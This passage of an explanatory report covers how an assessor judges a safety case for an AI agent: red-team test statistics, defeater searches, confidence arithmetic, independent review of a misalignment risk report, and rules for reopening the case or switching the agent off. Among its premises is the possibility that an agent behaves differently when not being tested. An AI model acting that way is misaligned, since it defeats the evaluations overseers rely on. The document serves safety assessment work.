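*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* includes a 22-field template for developers to complete for each model and each category of harm. The table shows how the operator might fill in the most important fields.

| Field | The operator's entry |
|---|---|
| Trial unit | One customer task, run once |
| Trials and failures | 30,000 and 0 |
| Correlation between trials | Close to zero: random tasks, with accounts and memory reset after each |
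| Upper confidence bound | 1 in 10,000, at 95% confidence |
| Chance of failure per trial | 1 in 10,000 for a dangerous agent, 1 in 100,000 for a safe one |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.067 |
| Threshold for release | 0.01, from a loss ratio of 100 and even prior odds |
| Coverage of real use | Tasks drawn at random from those that customers send |
| Harms too rare for this test | Any rate near 1 in 100,000; other evidence: none yet |

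The likelihood ratio does not meet the threshold, and the last row contains an admission that most developers would leave out. Kaur wants developers to make this admission openly and name the other evidence they rely on.

Another field gives the strongest claim that the test supports. Kaur ranks five possible claims from weakest to strongest. Any clean test supports the first, an upper bound on the failure rate. A larger test can support the second, that the test halves the odds that the system is dangerous, and a still larger one can support the third, that a dangerous system would have less than a 5% chance of passing. The fourth and fifth are that the test cuts the odds of danger tenfold and a hundredfold. If "dangerous" means 1 failure in 10,000 and "safe" means half that rate, the operator's test is just large enough to support the third claim. If "dangerous" means 1 in 100,000, it supports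 only the upper bound.

The template has no separate field for failures the scoring missed, runs the developer discarded, or the rule used to decide when to stop testing. The assessor has to ask about these, since any of them could make a record with no failures worthless.

Most public reports would leave much of the template blank. In a preliminary review of nine documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the documents described how much the trials depended on each other. Developers already have most of this information when they run a test, so an assessor can reasonably refuse to continue until they provide it.

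The EU's AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and to carry out and document adversarial testing. The code of practice adds that evaluations should have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, the result should be correct for the test itself, informative about behaviour outside it, and the same when someone repeats the work. Neither document sets a minimum number of trials, so complying with them doesn't show that a test was large enough. These duties fall on the supplier of the operator's model, but the operator can ask for the results.

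### Searching for defeaters

Barrett and colleagues recommend searching for flaws in stages and revising the case after each stage. The case's writers first attack their own argument, for example by imagining that the case has failed and asking what the most likely reason was. Colleagues who did not work on the case then look for flaws, followed by outsiders. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a trial, in which the defence and the prosecution are biased in opposite directions. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of accidental launch. One participant attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers' having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

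A checklist helps reviewers look beyond the first doubts that occur to them. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues sorted published defeaters into seven broad categories in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025). One category is logical fallacies, such as inferring that a battery is healthy because it has never had a fault. Another covers changes in the setting, such as stronger wind than expected, and a third covers weak evidence, such as wind tests that left out turbulence. The categories come from only six safety arguments, including the researchers' own work on drones, so a case with none of these defeaters may still have other flaws.

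The best evidence that such searches work comes from people who have tried them. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases. One said that their organisation had written a safety case for every release of a product, and that its first deliberate search for defeaters found about 25 problems nobody had noticed, about a dozen of them hard to fix. This is one person's recollection, but it is striking because the earlier cases had presumably satisfied the people who wrote them.

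Several interviewees said they did not know when to stop searching for defeaters. Two reviewers who work separately can provide a rough estimate of how many remain. Suppose one finds 12 defeaters and the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's defeaters, so probably found about half of all the defeaters, which puts the total at about 20. Together they found 16, so about four are probably still missing. The estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to notice the same obvious flaws, so it is better evidence that a search should continue than that it is complete.

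Barrett and colleagues would first investigate the doubts that are most likely to be right, most damaging if they are, and easiest to settle. The operator would therefore start by checking whether the test accounts were read-only, because an engineer can do that in an hour. It matters just as much whether the agent behaves differently when nobody is testing it, but that may take months to study.

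### Answering doubts and recording them

Hawkins lists five ways to answer a challenge. The author can:

- show that the challenge is wrong
- change the system or the argument
- add evidence that the disputed item is trustworthy
- add a claim about how people will operate the system
- arrange to monitor for the problem in use

The insulin pump example includes the objection that its own list of hazards may be incomplete, and experience with earlier pumps shows that the materials can cause allergic reactions. The response is to add that hazard to the list and to the argument, defend the process that produced the list, and set up a way for users to report new hazards.

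Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard record for each doubt, based on a review of 46 papers. It covers what the doubt affects, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, and how the developers have dealt with it. They found that some published defeaters amount to little more than "unless it doesn't work", which gives nobody anything to investigate. The operator's record for the read-only accounts might look like this:

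The case claims that the agent fails seriously on at most 1 test task in 10,000. One doubt is that deletions may have had no effect on the test accounts, in which case the 30,000 results would provide no evidence about deletion. To check this, an engineer deleted 50 records through the agent's own tools, and all 50 disappeared. The accounts may still have had different settings earlier in the test, and the doubt should be reviewed again if anyone changes the test environment.

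A long list of answered doubts can also mislead. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which the people writing a safety case fill the record with trivial doubts and leave out serious ones. The researchers have tried the cards on two example systems but have not yet studied how other people use them.

Safety engineers disagree about whether answering a doubt should raise confidence or only restore it. The answer depends on whether the assessor had already accounted for the doubt. If the assessor had allowed for a 5% chance that the accounts were read-only, ruling that out should raise confidence. If the possibility had never occurred to the assessor, the earlier confidence was too high, and ruling the possibility out at most justifies that earlier level.

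### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read a long safety case in minutes and propose defeaters, without the career interests a human reviewer may have. Barrett and colleagues suggest using models in this way. They also designed a panel of language models to estimate the probability of individual claims, based on the *Delphi method*, in which experts give estimates, see each other's reasoning and revise. They value the panel because outsiders could repeat the process and read the reasoning. But repeating the process can produce the same wrong estimate, especially if the models had similar training.

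Some researchers have looked for defeaters by combining language models with human checking, and others by analysing the meaning and logic of the argument. Gohar and colleagues describe both efforts as limited. An assessor who wants to rely on a language model should first measure how many flaws it misses, for example by planting ten in a copy of the case. Even if the model finds all ten, its miss rate for flaws of that kind could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% upper bound. Assessors should also test human reviewers this way, which is seldom done.

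### Combining the doubts

Two simple methods turn confidence in the parts of an argument into confidence in the whole. The *product* method multiplies the probabilities of all the claims that the argument needs:

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

This is correct if the doubts are independent. The *sum-of-doubts* method adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 1:

1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)].

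This gives a minimum that holds however the doubts are related. If the result is below zero, the minimum is zero.

Barrett and colleagues applied both methods to a claim that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-assisted cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. They gave the three supporting claims invented probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%, and allowed for doubts about the side claims. The product method gave an overall probability of 20%, and the sum of doubts gave zero. To reach 95% overall, each of the seven components would need a probability of about 99.3% by either method. Barrett and colleagues expect that level to be extremely difficult to reach for any claim, and their example covered only a small fragment of a full safety case.

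The operator's case has a statistical step at 95% confidence. It also needs six premises:

- The trials were independent.
- The record is complete.
- The checking software reports every serious failure.
- The operator drew the tasks at random.
- The agent had the same permissions in the test as in service.
- The agent behaves the same way in service as in the test.

If the assessor is 99% sure of each premise, the product is

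0.95 × 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.89,

and the sum of doubts also gives 89%. This figure describes how far to trust the whole procedure for producing a bound, not how likely this particular agent is to meet it. It also concerns a rate ten times higher than the operator needs.

The calculation is most useful for finding the weakest premise. The operator has no evidence yet that its agent behaves the same way in service as in testing, so 99% is generous for that premise. If the assessor puts it at 70%, the overall figure falls to 63%. Running 50% more test tasks would then raise the statistical confidence to 99% but the overall figure only to 66%. Evidence that raised the weak premise to 90% would bring the overall figure to 81%.

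The figure works badly as a pass mark because it rewards authors for leaving things out. If the operator omitted three of its six premises, the score would rise from 89% to 92%, although the argument would be no stronger. Bloomfield and Rushby give a more extreme example, in which a four-level argument ends up with about 7% confidence even though every piece of evidence and every assumption has 99%. They allow assessors to adjust such results by hand, but the final figure then depends on the assessor's opinion as well as the method.

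### Doubts about the numbers themselves

More elaborate methods for calculating confidence exist, but they have not solved the problem. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined twelve published methods and found that they could give implausible results. Diemert and colleagues report that the two also had little success reproducing the published examples, and that they concluded such methods need more validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

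Practitioners mostly avoid numerical methods for judging a safety case. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, all of whom had used some form of review. Twelve had used defeaters and nine had used checklists, but only two had used a numerical method on a real system, and 13 had a negative opinion of such methods. Some thought a baseless number was worse than none, because people trust numbers. One wondered how anybody would defend a figure of 86% to a regulator. The researchers recruited from their own professional networks, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. The popularity of review also doesn't show that it works, and one participant thought people trusted it too much.

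A single probability also doesn't show how much the assessor doesn't know. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) gives the example of a die with a star on one side, blanks on two others, and three sides that nobody has seen. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the *belief* in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so the *plausibility* is 4/6. Someone who has to give one probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star.

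The assessor could describe the operator's weakest premise in the same way. Suppose the evidence that the agent behaves the same in service has a weight of 0.3, the evidence against it has 0.1, and the remaining 0.6 is ignorance. Belief is then 30% and plausibility 90%. Lohn's formula for a single probability divides 0.3 by 0.4, the combined weight of the evidence for and against, which gives 75%. A manager who hears only "75%" would not know that most of the relevant evidence is missing.

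Lohn admits that the mathematics has its own problems. When experts disagree, different rules for combining their views can give different answers, some of them paradoxical. In one example, two experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 15% and 20% and claim no ignorance. One rule combines these into a belief and a plausibility of about 4% each, while another gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. The operator's assessor can skip the rules and ask, as Lohn recommends for each premise, how strong the evidence is for it and how strong the evidence is against it.

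### Independent review

The head of risk works for the operator, so someone outside the company should also examine the case. Kaur thinks independent evaluators are most useful for judging the design of a test, including whether it is large enough and covers the right cases. They can do this best before the test begins, when the operator can still change the plan.

In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of the section of Anthropic's risk report on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and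 was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The distinction matters because the reviewer's main reason for agreeing, the model's limited capability, will no longer hold as models improve. If the supplier made the same claim about a much more capable model, the weaknesses in its evidence would matter much more.

An outside reviewer of the operator's case should see the raw logs, the discarded runs and the settings of the test accounts. A reviewer who receives only the finished document can check little more than its logic.

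### Making the decision

Bloomfield and Rushby want the assessor to finish with a signed *sentencing statement*. Its verdict may be that the system is safe enough, that it is unsafe, or that the case is too weak to decide. In it, the assessor also explains how the evidence leads to the claim, which doubts they explored, how they guarded against bias, and what evidence would have proved the claim false. Having to write this down makes it harder to approve a case without understanding it.

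Some doubts will remain. Bloomfield and Rushby call a doubt *significant* if its risk is too high to accept, and the authors then have to remove or reduce it. A *minor* doubt is acceptable alone but may not be in large numbers, so ten might be tolerable where a hundred would not. *Negligible* doubts are harmless even together. (Only doubts of the last two kinds are compatible with an indefeasible case.)

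The operator's assessor might write:

The case does not support releasing the agent for 1,000,000 tasks a month. The operator needs a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 at that volume, but the test supports only 1 in 10,000. There is also no evidence yet that the agent behaves in service as it did in the test. If a pilot in which staff approve every deletion provides that evidence, the case will support a release limited to 100,000 tasks a month. If the rate of serious failures in the pilot is above 1 in 10,000, that would prove the claim false.

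The managers may still release the agent more widely, perhaps because a competitor has done so. If they do, they accept a risk that the case does not cover, and the record should show who accepted it and why.

### When to reopen the case

The assessor should set the conditions for reopening the case before release, while nobody has a live service to defend. These should include any change to the model, its instructions or its tools, a workload above the agreed limit, a relevant change in the law, and the discovery of a new defeater. An expiry date is also sensible, because customers' requests may change gradually without meeting any of these conditions.

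The operator also needs a rule for when failures should reopen the case. Suppose it releases the agent for 100,000 tasks a month and reopens the case after any month with four or more serious failures. If the agent fails on 1 task in 100,000, chance alone will reopen the case in about 2% of months. If it fails on 1 in 10,000, the case will reopen in about 99% of months. If the operator instead waited for an eleventh failure, one more than the tolerated ten, it would miss the higher failure rate in more than half of all months.

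The rule works only if the operator hears about the failures and someone has the authority to act on them. The safety case should name the person who will count the failures each month and the person who can switch the agent off.
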